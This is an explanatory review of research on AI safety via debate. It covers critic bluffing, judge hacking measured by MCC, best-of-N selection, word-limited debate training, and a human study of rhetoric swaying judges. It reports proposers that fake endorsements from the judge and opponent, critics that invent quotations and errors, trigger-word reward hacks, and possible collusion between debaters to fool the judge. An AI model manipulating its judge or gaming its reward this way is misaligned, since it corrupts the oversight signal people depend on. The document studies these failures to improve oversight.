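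The other repair is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic would lose the last word, and the proposer could use its final statement to defend the solution against a back-stab in advance. But the critic could still make a new accusation that nobody answers. The team doesn't know whether such repairs would together produce a sound protocol or whether each would expose a subtler failure. Google DeepMind's researchers tried limiting the length of critiques instead.

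### Why the proposer kept improving

Under the reward formula given earlier, the judge only has to accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones, so the proposer could improve even while the judge rejected more and more of its correct solutions. The low acceptance rate itself did little harm because Wells and colleagues ran eight debates per question and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its eight rewards. This cancels out a low acceptance rate that affects all eight attempts equally.

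Suppose that four of the eight solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts correct solutions 20% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. The average reward is then 0.125. Correct solutions earn 0.075 more than this on average, and wrong ones earn 0.075 less, so training makes correct solutions more likely even though the judge rejects 80% of them. A perfect judge would also make correct solutions more likely, but the difference from the average reward would be 0.5 instead of 0.075.

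Individual groups of eight are noisy. The judge rejects everything in about a third of them, so the proposer learns nothing from those. It accepts only correct solutions in 48%, only wrong ones in 8%, and some of each in the remaining 11%. Useful groups outnumber harmful ones by about six to one, so the proposer improves over thousands of groups.

A judge that accepted 95% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones would give the proposer just as strong an incentive to be correct, because the gap between the two acceptance rates (a − b in the formula) is again 15 percentage points.

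The example also shows why judge accuracy is a poor measure of the proposer's progress. When half of the solutions are correct, this judge gives the right verdict 57.5% of the time. When 90% are correct, its accuracy falls to 27.5%, even though it accepts correct and incorrect solutions at the same rates as before. It rejects most solutions, so it is wrong more often as the proposer improves.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such a gap means over a whole training run. They write J for the gap and p for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. In their simplest model, p changes at the rate

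−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero, stay as common as they were if it is zero, and take over if it is below zero. As long as J stays positive, a smaller J only makes learning slower.

The σ appears because their training algorithm divides rewards by their spread. Wells and colleagues only subtracted the average, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that the strength of the signal is then proportional to J. With acceptance rates of 20% and 5%, J is 0.15, so the proposer would need almost seven times as many steps as with a perfect judge.

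Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model to write programs while randomly flipping some of its rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The kind of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, the model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones. It reached 20.8% with clean rewards, so the slower learning reduced accuracy in a run of fixed length.

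A bluffing critic mainly causes correct answers to be rejected. Elasky and colleagues explain that this error is less harmful than accepting a wrong answer, because it only withholds a reward instead of teaching a model that flawed reasoning is fine.

Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern at Google DeepMind. In one experiment with a weakened judge, they told the critic to mislead the judge. The critic made up arithmetic errors and the judge believed they were real, but the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

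### Other reasons for the rise

The gap may not explain all of the improvement. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model had nearly mastered these problems before training, and Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning to finish within the limit. Almost any judge would reward that, because an unfinished solution looks bad even to a weak judge. This might be why accuracy rose in consultancy too.

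Qwen models have also improved on MATH problems for reasons unrelated to the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on a subset of MATH with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. One suggestion is that the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the problems in the subset, whereas Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%.

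Wells and colleagues used a later Qwen model and didn't run a comparison with random rewards, so it's unclear how much of their gain random rewards would also have produced. Random rewards wouldn't explain why the runs with a critic did better than consultancy, but that difference was measured with only one seed.

### When the gap no longer protects the proposer

The proposer's protection depends on the judge accepting correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. The critic has a reason to close that gap because it gains whenever the judge accepts fewer solutions, whether or not the rejected ones are correct. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts 3% of correct solutions and 3% of incorrect ones, J is zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

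This danger grows as the proposer improves, because more of the critic's reward then comes from bluffing. When 90% of solutions are correct, lowering the acceptance rate for correct solutions by one percentage point earns the critic nine times as much as lowering the rate for wrong ones by the same amount. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, proposer accuracy rose throughout training, which suggests that the gap stayed open, though a longer run might have closed it.

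Debate training would push models toward wrong solutions only if the judge accepted them more often than correct ones. That could happen on questions where the correct argument is long and awkward and the tempting wrong one is tidy, because a critic would find more to criticize in the correct one.

A positive gap can also hide a trick that fools the judge. Suppose one in ten wrong solutions uses a phrase that gets it accepted 41% of the time, and the judge accepts only 1% of the rest. The average for wrong solutions is still 5%, so the gap is unchanged. But a wrong solution with the phrase now earns twice as much as a correct one, so training will make the phrase more common and push the average above 5%.

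Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a model can cause a checker's errors matters more than how many errors there are. Models usually still learn when the errors are random, though more slowly, but accuracy can collapse when a model can trigger the errors itself. In one experiment they cover, a checker for arithmetic answers wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended up at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A trick that worked only half the time didn't cause this collapse, because it didn't earn enough reward.

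A critic should help against tricks of this sort, since it can tell the judge to ignore the phrase. That may be one reason why the proposer's accuracy did not collapse in the debates with the Llama judge, even though the critics learned to bluff. This defense works only if the critic notices the trick and the judge believes the critic.

Averages can also hide exceptions among questions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The tests were informative on average, and training didn't make wrong programs more common. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and the buggy programs were concentrated on certain tasks.

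For training to work, the proposer must sometimes get the answer right. Rad and colleagues note that if a model never answers a question correctly, training has no correct answer to reinforce, however good the judge is.

Even if the protection holds, the bluffing may matter, because the same model learns to be both proposer and critic. One could argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable since, as Wells and colleagues point out, users would normally see only the proposer's solution. But they hope to use debate to train AI systems that do alignment research, and a system that has practised condemning correct work could review other people's work poorly.

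### Optimizing each side separately

Developers could avoid rewarding bluffs by not training the critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, tested how much they would lose by doing so. Jacob Pfau worked on both this study and the one by Wells and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent.

The team used best-of-N instead of training, which let them strengthen each side separately. Earlier studies had used the method to pick persuasive arguments for assigned answers, but here the proposer wrote its own solutions.

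1. The debater model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer format, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. The judge reads each exchange and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the critic's best-of-N favours the critiques that leave this probability lowest.
4. The average probability over the favoured critiques becomes the solution's score.
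5. The proposer's best-of-N favours the solutions with the highest scores, and the researchers check how often those solutions are really correct.

A hypothetical example shows why a stronger critic ought to help. Suppose a correct solution and a wrong one each have three possible critiques. Depending on which critique the judge reads, its confidence is 60%, 50% or 40% in the correct solution, and 90%, 80% or 10% in the wrong one. The wrong solution scores higher on average if the critiques are chosen at random (60% to 50%), but the correct one scores higher if the judge reads the strongest critique of each (40% to 10%).

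In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning mode switched off, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The team also tried two other debater models and two other judges. They used only 28 questions, partly because the debaters alone cost about $500 per question. Ten were programming problems, and the rest were ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sonnet usually got each question wrong but sometimes got it right.

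Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy while the judge's approval rose, so selection alone was enough to produce judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy on programs and proofs. Adding rebuttals helped further on programs and puzzles but did harm on proofs.

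A longer debate also contains more text, so the team removed the critic and let the proposer think for up to about as many tokens as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on proofs.

Strengthening the critic by best-of-10 made almost no difference to average accuracy, but it helped on five of the ten programming problems. According to Arcadia Alignment, the critic could work out an input that made the program fail on these problems. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find one. It tried several inputs, admitted that the program handled them correctly, and still insisted that some other input would break it. Selecting harder for critiques that persuade the judge reduced accuracy on that problem.

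One of the successes is less reassuring than it looks. The problem asks for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a centre joined to two outer points, miscalculated, and concluded that the formula's answer of 6 was right. The judge was 59% confident in the program after reading it. In the strongest critique, the critic tested the same case and said that the true answer was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

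The true answer is 5, because reaching the first outer point takes one move and reaching the second takes four more on average. The program was wrong, so the critic deserved to win, but the critic's calculation was wrong too. Best-of-N favoured that calculation because it convinced the judge, and would have favoured it just as much if the program had been correct.

In a follow-up posted in the comments, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking out the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Averaging makes the score less dependent on one lucky or unlucky critique, and it doesn't require a critic with any incentive to bluff.

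The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic. Selecting the most damaging critiques from a small pool makes the estimates noisier, and with so few questions a small gain would be hard to detect. An ordinary critic had also undone most of the harm from optimizing the proposer, so a stronger one had little left to fix. The debaters couldn't reason in private, so critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge was less likely to accept it. The judge had to answer with a single word, but the conclusions were much the same when it could reason first on the programming problems. They were also similar on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet sometimes got right.

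Reinforcement learning may require training the critic as well as the proposer. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the two sides must train together. The results may differ from those under best-of-N because a proposer that trains for many steps can learn which mistakes a frozen critic overlooks and make more of them.

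## Google DeepMind's debate training with word limits

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that debate training can hold off judge hacking on mathematics problems if the critic has to be brief. Without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

### Four ways to reward the same model

The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. Half were for training and half for testing. Copies of one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model debated, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The proposer's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic, if there was one, received the rest. Working alone, the judge model solved about 67% of the test problems. The debaters' model started slightly below that but soon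 overtook it.

The team compared four kinds of training:

- **No critic.** The proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- **One critique.** A critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
- **Critique and rebuttal.** The proposer also replies to the critic, so it has the last word.
- **True answers.** A program compares the final answer with the answer key, and no judge takes part. This shows roughly how much the model could improve with a perfect reward.

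Both debaters could reason privately at any length before writing the text the judge read. Critiques and rebuttals, but not solutions, were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A debater that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess.

### Measuring judge hacking

Because judge accuracy also depends on how often the proposer is right, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. It depends on four counts. TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts and FN the number that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions that it accepts and TN the number that it rejects. Then

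MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The result is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and close to 0 if the judge is guessing. As Chicco and Jurman (2020) explain in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, it is high only when all four counts are good, whereas accuracy can look good because one kind of case is very common. Here is an example with invented figures for 100 solutions at a time:

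| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 55 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 80% | 0.56 |
| After the proposer learns to fool the judge | 74 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 79% | 0.34 |
| After the critic learns to fool the judge | 8 | 67 | 1 | 24 | 32% | 0.10 |

In the second row, the judge accepts 20 of the 25 wrong solutions. Its accuracy barely reflects this, because most solutions are now correct and it accepts nearly all of those. The MCC falls whichever side fools the judge, so the team treated a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking.

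The MCC can also fall a little when the judge hasn't changed. In the notation used earlier, where p is the proposer's accuracy and a and b are the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, it equals

(a − b) √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))),

where q is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. With a and b fixed at their values in the first row, the MCC is 0.56 when 65% of solutions are correct, 0.53 when 75% are, and 0.41 when 90% are. Accuracy in these experiments peaked between 72% and 78%, so this effect was probably small. It also can't explain a fall in the MCC at a time when the proposer's accuracy is falling too.

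### A slightly higher peak that lasted

Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked early and then declined while its reward kept rising, and the MCC dropped steadily. With one critique, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the MCC held up for much longer.

| Training | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| No critic | 72.6% |
| One critique | 74.7% |
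| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. The table also makes the runs without a critic look better than they would in practice, because the team used the answer key to find each run's best point. A developer without an answer key would see only a rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training.

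The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The peaks also come from different numbers of runs. The debate figure pools four runs, one for each word limit and one with different instructions for the critic. The figure without a critic pools three, and the figure for true answers comes from a single run.

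A bigger concern is that the debate runs learned more slowly. To keep training with two players stable, the team cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that changes less at each step will also take longer to learn to fool the judge. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show how much of debate's stability came from slower learning. But slower learning alone doesn't readily explain the plateau, because the debaters seemed to have stopped improving by then.

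The team checked this by pairing proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Win rates within self-play are a poor measure of progress because they stay level if both sides improve equally. But a proposer that has improved should do better than its earlier version against the same critic. By this test, the critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. The team saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

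### What the proposer learned without a critic

Proposers trained without a critic learned to write in an authoritative tone, take mathematical shortcuts and declare problems flawed. They also began to impersonate the judge and, because their instructions still mentioned an opponent called Bob, to write remarks for Bob. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%.

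In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, letter 8 has already been typed. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 always comes next. This is wrong because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. Including those cases gives 704.

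The proposer followed its solution with a long series of endorsements from an imaginary Bob, who agreed with each step and could find no flaws, and an imaginary judge, who found the argument easy to follow. The real judge repeated the proposer's reasoning and accepted its answer of 128.

During training without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was not being trained, so the proposer's solutions must have caused the change. A judge that writes less is also less likely to work out the answer itself.

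Endorsements like these can go at the end of any solution. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, models rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. Models rewarded for winning the judge's verdict showed a smaller gap in reward between new and practised problems. The team concluded that skill at convincing the judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics, probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool might therefore be enough to teach the model a trick that it uses everywhere.

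With a critic present, the proposer didn't develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The team doesn't know exactly how the critic prevented these habits. Some critiques worked as the theory says they should. In one problem, the proposer derived a lower bound for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that an equation needing three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge checked this, agreed and rejected the answer.

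### Critics with unlimited space

These results depend on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The team attributes this to the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer text that people also show. According to Kenton and colleagues' blog post about the study, the proposer's accuracy also collapsed.

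The outcome was worse than in the smaller study by Wells and colleagues, where the proposer kept improving despite the critic's spurious critiques. Part of the reason may be that the proposer learns nothing from a problem when the judge rejects every attempt. That would stop it from improving, but wouldn't by itself make it worse. Perhaps the judge accepted the few remaining solutions for reasons that had little to do with correctness. Learning to write long attacks may also have interfered with learning to solve problems, since one model did both.

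The critic had an advantage even before it learned to be verbose, because it writes after seeing the solution and can tailor its attack, whereas the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. Limiting the length of the critique but not the solution makes the contest more even.

Instructions didn't have that effect. The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. The judge's instructions said to ignore persuasive language and to expect objections even to correct solutions. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same as under an alternative prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution.

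The rewards give the critic a reason to object even to correct solutions. When the judge is sure to accept a correct solution, the critic earns nothing by conceding, but complaining about the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether the numbers have to be real, may sway one verdict in eight and earn it 0.125. Kenton and colleagues saw many complaints of this kind, which occasionally won part of the reward but seldom a majority of the verdicts. The critic also learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, and the judge found those objections more convincing.

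All three word limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debates, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The team didn't report results for limits between 150 words and no limit, so it is unclear how high the limit can go before problems appear. A developer without an answer key could notice that the critic wins nearly every debate, but it would be harder to notice a limit that was only somewhat too loose.

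A tight word limit can also keep the critic from exposing a wrong answer. Some errors are too subtle to explain in 100 words, and the rules of this experiment make the problem worse because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. A flawed argument can still reach the right number, so finding a mistake in the reasoning doesn't prove the answer wrong. To check the answer, the critic or the judge may have to solve the problem again from the beginning, and the critic has little room to do so. If the critic can't make its point, the judge may accept the wrong answer, and the proposer earns a reward for it.

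The word limit therefore addresses one known bias, but it doesn't make a short lie any less rewarding. Kenton and colleagues say they want to replace it with rules that let the critic explain itself without letting it exploit the judge. They also suggest using a stronger judge, though that gives up part of the purpose of debate.

### Whether a lying critic matters

The post argues that it is acceptable for the critic to lie because developers keep only the proposer's first answer. It compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A proposer facing such a critic has to write solutions that are very hard to attack.

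The attorney comparison fits the objections about skipped steps better than it fits the rest. According to the same post, critics tried to point out specific mistakes where there were any, but they also made "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge", with capital letters and demands that it reject a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The team regards this as judge hacking and wants to reduce it. Training also rewarded this behaviour in the same model that writes the solutions. Separate models would avoid that but take twice as much memory.

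### A weaker judge and the value of a rebuttal

The standard judge could solve many of the problems on its own, so it didn't have to rely on the debate. To test a judge that relied more on the debate, the team turned off its private reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words.

Without a critic, the proposer now hacked the judge faster, writing remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic improved both the MCC and the proposer's accuracy, and following the critique with a rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to its level with the standard judge and a single critique. Preliminary runs with the standard judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal, probably because that judge was already doing well.

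The objection about learning rates also applies less to the comparison between one critique and two replies, since both formats are debates. If anything, the solutions got less training in the longer format, where they were one of three trained turns instead of one of two.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. With a weak judge and no rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. It put these accusations in bold and capitals. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. The judge could have caught the invented quotations by checking the solution, but it was easily swayed.

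A rebuttal lets the proposer answer the critic's objections. In one debate, the proposer correctly solved an equation, and the critic urged the judge to scrutinize one calculus step without naming any error. The proposer explained in a few sentences why the step was standard, and the judge accepted the solution. Across these runs, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal. But the proposer had also learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic, so the rebuttals also added some rhetoric.

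Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals made verdicts neither better nor worse. Their debaters weren't learning from the verdicts, and a rebuttal has more to correct when the critic is learning to bluff. The two studies also used different judges and tasks, so training may not be the whole explanation.

The MCC started lower with a weak judge and a rebuttal than with the standard judge and one critique, but it fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level for keeping the proposer accurate. This fits the earlier point that a small but stable gap between a and b slows learning without reversing it.

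### Debaters told to mislead

The team also started some training runs from debaters with bad instructions. In some of these, the prompt told the proposer to solve the problem privately, plant a subtle error and present a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the model did as it was told, sometimes clumsily. It jumped to answers that its own working didn't support, and in one solution it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

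In another early solution, the proposer showed that its method had found no number with the required property, but still gave 1,024 as the answer. The judge rejected it, but only after long, confused reasoning in which it made an arithmetic error and at one point declared that 1,024 was the known correct answer. Averaging eight verdicts makes sense because a single verdict from such a judge depends partly on luck.

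As training went on, the proposer ignored the prompt and solved the problems properly. Its accuracy started much lower than usual but reached a similar peak, both with and without a critic. Presumably the judge was more likely to accept a correct solution than one with a planted error. After the peak, the runs without a critic were again less stable.

Training didn't correct every bad instruction. In some runs with the weak judge, the critic was also instructed to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. Defending a wrong solution lowers the critic's reward, but its reward already encourages attacking correct ones. In these runs, mentioned earlier, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors without holding back the proposer's accuracy, though the judge's verdicts got worse.

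The team acknowledges that these runs are a mild test. A model that is following a misleading prompt only has to stop following it, but one that learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change. Kenton and colleagues also note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that AI systems that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before a model has any inclination to collude.

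### Alternatives without a critic

The team also tried a simpler way to get the same benefit. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The proposer hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that saw one solution at a time.

A likely reason is that many pairs contain two correct solutions or two wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct and the two in each pair are independent, 58% of pairs are like this (0.7² + 0.3²). Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, which makes such pairs even more common. The judge still has to choose between the two solutions, so its choice can only reward something other than correctness.

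The team also asked the proposer to divide its solution into short, numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell quickly. The team suspects that formatting diverted the model's effort from the mathematics. Allowing debates to end in a draw was a possible way to spare the critic from having to attack correct solutions, but it didn't help either. These experiments were preliminary, and a better version of one of the ideas might still work.

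### Critics rewarded for the truth

Another way to stop the critic from bluffing is to reward it for the right verdict instead of for a rejection. This requires an answer key, so it wouldn't work on the problems debate is meant to solve, but it shows what the critic can do. The team froze the proposer and trained critics in two ways.

In one version, the critic judged whether the solution was correct and earned a reward only for being right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, the critic earned a reward when it convinced the frozen judge of the correct verdict, either by defending a correct solution or by refuting a wrong one. It improved only slowly at this.

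So the model could learn to recognise the truth but had difficulty getting the judge to accept it. The judge may have stuck too closely to its initial verdict, or its verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from. Critics without a word limit had quickly learned to make the judge reject almost everything. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and opponents differed, but they suggest that exploiting this judge was easier than convincing it of the truth. That would limit how much a better critic could help, and may partly explain why debate didn't reach the accuracy achieved with true answers.

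### Tasks without an answer key

Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with training on an AI judge's verdicts alone, but note that judge exploitation remains an open problem. The evidence so far comes from mathematics, which the team chose because answers are easy to check. The proposer and critic never saw the answer key during debate training, but the researchers could use it to see when accuracy was collapsing and confirm that their word limits had worked.

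Mathematics may also make the critic's job unusually easy. An objection about an equation is right or wrong, and a competent judge can test it. A judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible but empty objection from a good one when the question is about the quality of an essay or the best reading of a long document. Kenton and colleagues call this the most important open question about their results. Their judge and debaters were also closely related models, and a person judging a much more capable system could make different kinds of mistakes.

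For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest keeping a more powerful AI judge out of training and using its verdicts as a proxy for the truth. If the training judge's approval rises while the stronger judge's doesn't, the debaters are probably exploiting the training judge. Agreement between the two would be less informative, because the models trained with reasoning judges in the earlier experiments also fooled a stronger judge.

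## Detective debates with rhetoric added on purpose

Debaters that learned to win with bold type and accusations also changed the substance of their arguments, so the training runs can't show how much the style alone helped them win. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by adding rhetoric to finished debates and asking people to judge them.

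### One debate in seventeen versions

The debates are about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a dinner party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in carpets. The other suspect in the debate is Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest in a baggy suit with large pockets. For each story, the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious.

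Two AI debaters each accuse one of the suspects. Both recount the facts, make their accusations, and then rebut each other's. They may interpret the facts differently but may not invent any. The judge reads the debate but not the story.

The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four kinds of rhetoric. The opening statements and all of the other side's turns stayed the same.

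| Rhetoric | What the rewritten side does | Shift towards that side, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early fact and measures all later evidence against it | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Uses a flawed inference, such as judging someone's whole character by one outburst | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
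| Length | Adds a second reason, with its own facts and explanation | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

The instructions for jargon included a sample argument about a witness who made a mistake about timing. The argument called the mistake "a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure". This wording adds no evidence, but it makes the witness sound more reliable.

Each story has one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, because the researchers applied each of four kinds of rhetoric to each side and made two variants every time. Across the four stories, that makes 68 debates.

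Adding rhetoric to each side in turn let the researchers count how often judges chose the manipulated side, whether or not it was right. If only the false side had used rhetoric, a drop in accuracy could have meant that the rewriting merely confused the judges. If only the true side had used it, judges who were following the rhetoric would have looked more accurate.

### A shift of 8.6 points

The study recruited participants online and kept 369 after exclusions. Each judged one debate and earned an extra $0.50 for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. Across all four kinds of rhetoric, verdicts shifted towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single kind had a statistically significant effect alone, and there was no evidence that their effects differed. Only about 75 people judged debates with each kind, so the study could easily have missed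 a real 8.6-point effect from any one of them.

The published counts also show what happened to judge accuracy. The table includes the six AI judges the researchers used to screen the debates.

| Who used rhetoric | People who chose the true culprit | AI judges that chose the true culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 51% | 54% |
| The true side | about 60% | 78% |
| The false side | about 43% | 28% |

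The effect on the AI judges is partly a result of how the debates were selected. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of the six judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They regenerated any debate that failed this test until it passed.

The estimate for people also depends on the statistical model's assumption that rhetoric helps both speakers equally, which the raw figures don't show. The first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when it had the rhetoric and 49.7% when its opponent did, and half of that difference is 8.6 points. But the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts in the plain debates, so rhetoric didn't visibly help it. This could be chance, since only 72 people judged the plain debates. The interval also reflects only the choice of participants, and four other stories might have given a different result.

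The length condition tests more than style because the longer version adds a reason as well as words. One participant accused the colonel because his large pockets gave him a better opportunity to steal the necklace. In the material prepared for the debates, the pockets are part of the second reason for accusing him, the kind of reason the longer version adds. This participant may have responded to extra evidence, as a judge should.

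### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about biased arguments. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the kind of rhetoric.

Participants who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the rhetoric may lead people to discount it. People may also be more willing to call an argument biased after they have rejected it. Those who identified the manipulated side were no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%), because discounting an argument only helps when the argument is wrong. Familiarity with the kind of rhetoric in the debate made no difference either.

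This casts some doubt on the transcript review by Michael and colleagues, who attributed very few wrong verdicts to rhetoric. If judges seldom notice what sways them, people who read the transcripts afterwards could miss it too.

Many participants also explained their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, but almost all of the advantage comes from the necklace debates, where people who relied on it were right in 29 of 34 cases and the others in 4 of 16. The main physical clue in that story is the marks left by Fiona's heels, so citing it was almost the same as naming her as the thief. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse (63% against 76%). In the remaining two stories, hardly anybody cited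 it.

Physical evidence didn't protect people from rhetoric either. Those who relied on it sided with the manipulated debater in 31 of 45 cases. People who pointed to inconsistencies sided with the manipulated debater in only 2 of 8 cases, but eight cases are too few to draw a conclusion from.

### Whether debate is compromised

The experiment shows that wording can sway a person's verdict even after the other side has spoken. The paper's title goes further than that.

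One problem is that the other side's turns stayed the same when rhetoric was added, so nobody told the judge that a technical phrase was empty or that one outburst doesn't make someone a thief. Even in the plain debates, the debaters replied to a planned summary of each other's case instead of the actual words. This design kept everything else constant, but it removed the refutations that are supposed to make debate work.

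In the plain debates, the true side also had almost no advantage for rhetoric to reduce. People choosing between two suspects were right 51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. A judge who finds two cases equally convincing has little besides presentation to go on. On the website where the stories appeared, readers cast 4,494 guilty votes for the four culprits and 1,986 for the four rivals, so the full stories seem to have pointed to the culprits more clearly than the debates did.

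The logistic model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how the same rhetoric would affect a more informative debate. The rhetoric has an estimated strength of 0.37 on the model's scale. When the false side uses it, the true side's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 41%, but only from 88% to 84% if the judge is otherwise as accurate as the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates. This assumes that the effects of rhetoric and evidence add together as they do in the model, an assumption Liu and colleagues didn't test. Kovařík and Carey had called for research on how gradually debate fails as its judge departs from the ideal. To answer that, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with debates in which the true side has a clear advantage.

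Rhetoric also helped the true side about as much as the false side, so its effects might cancel out in self-play. The study didn't test this, because none of its 68 debates had rhetoric on both sides.

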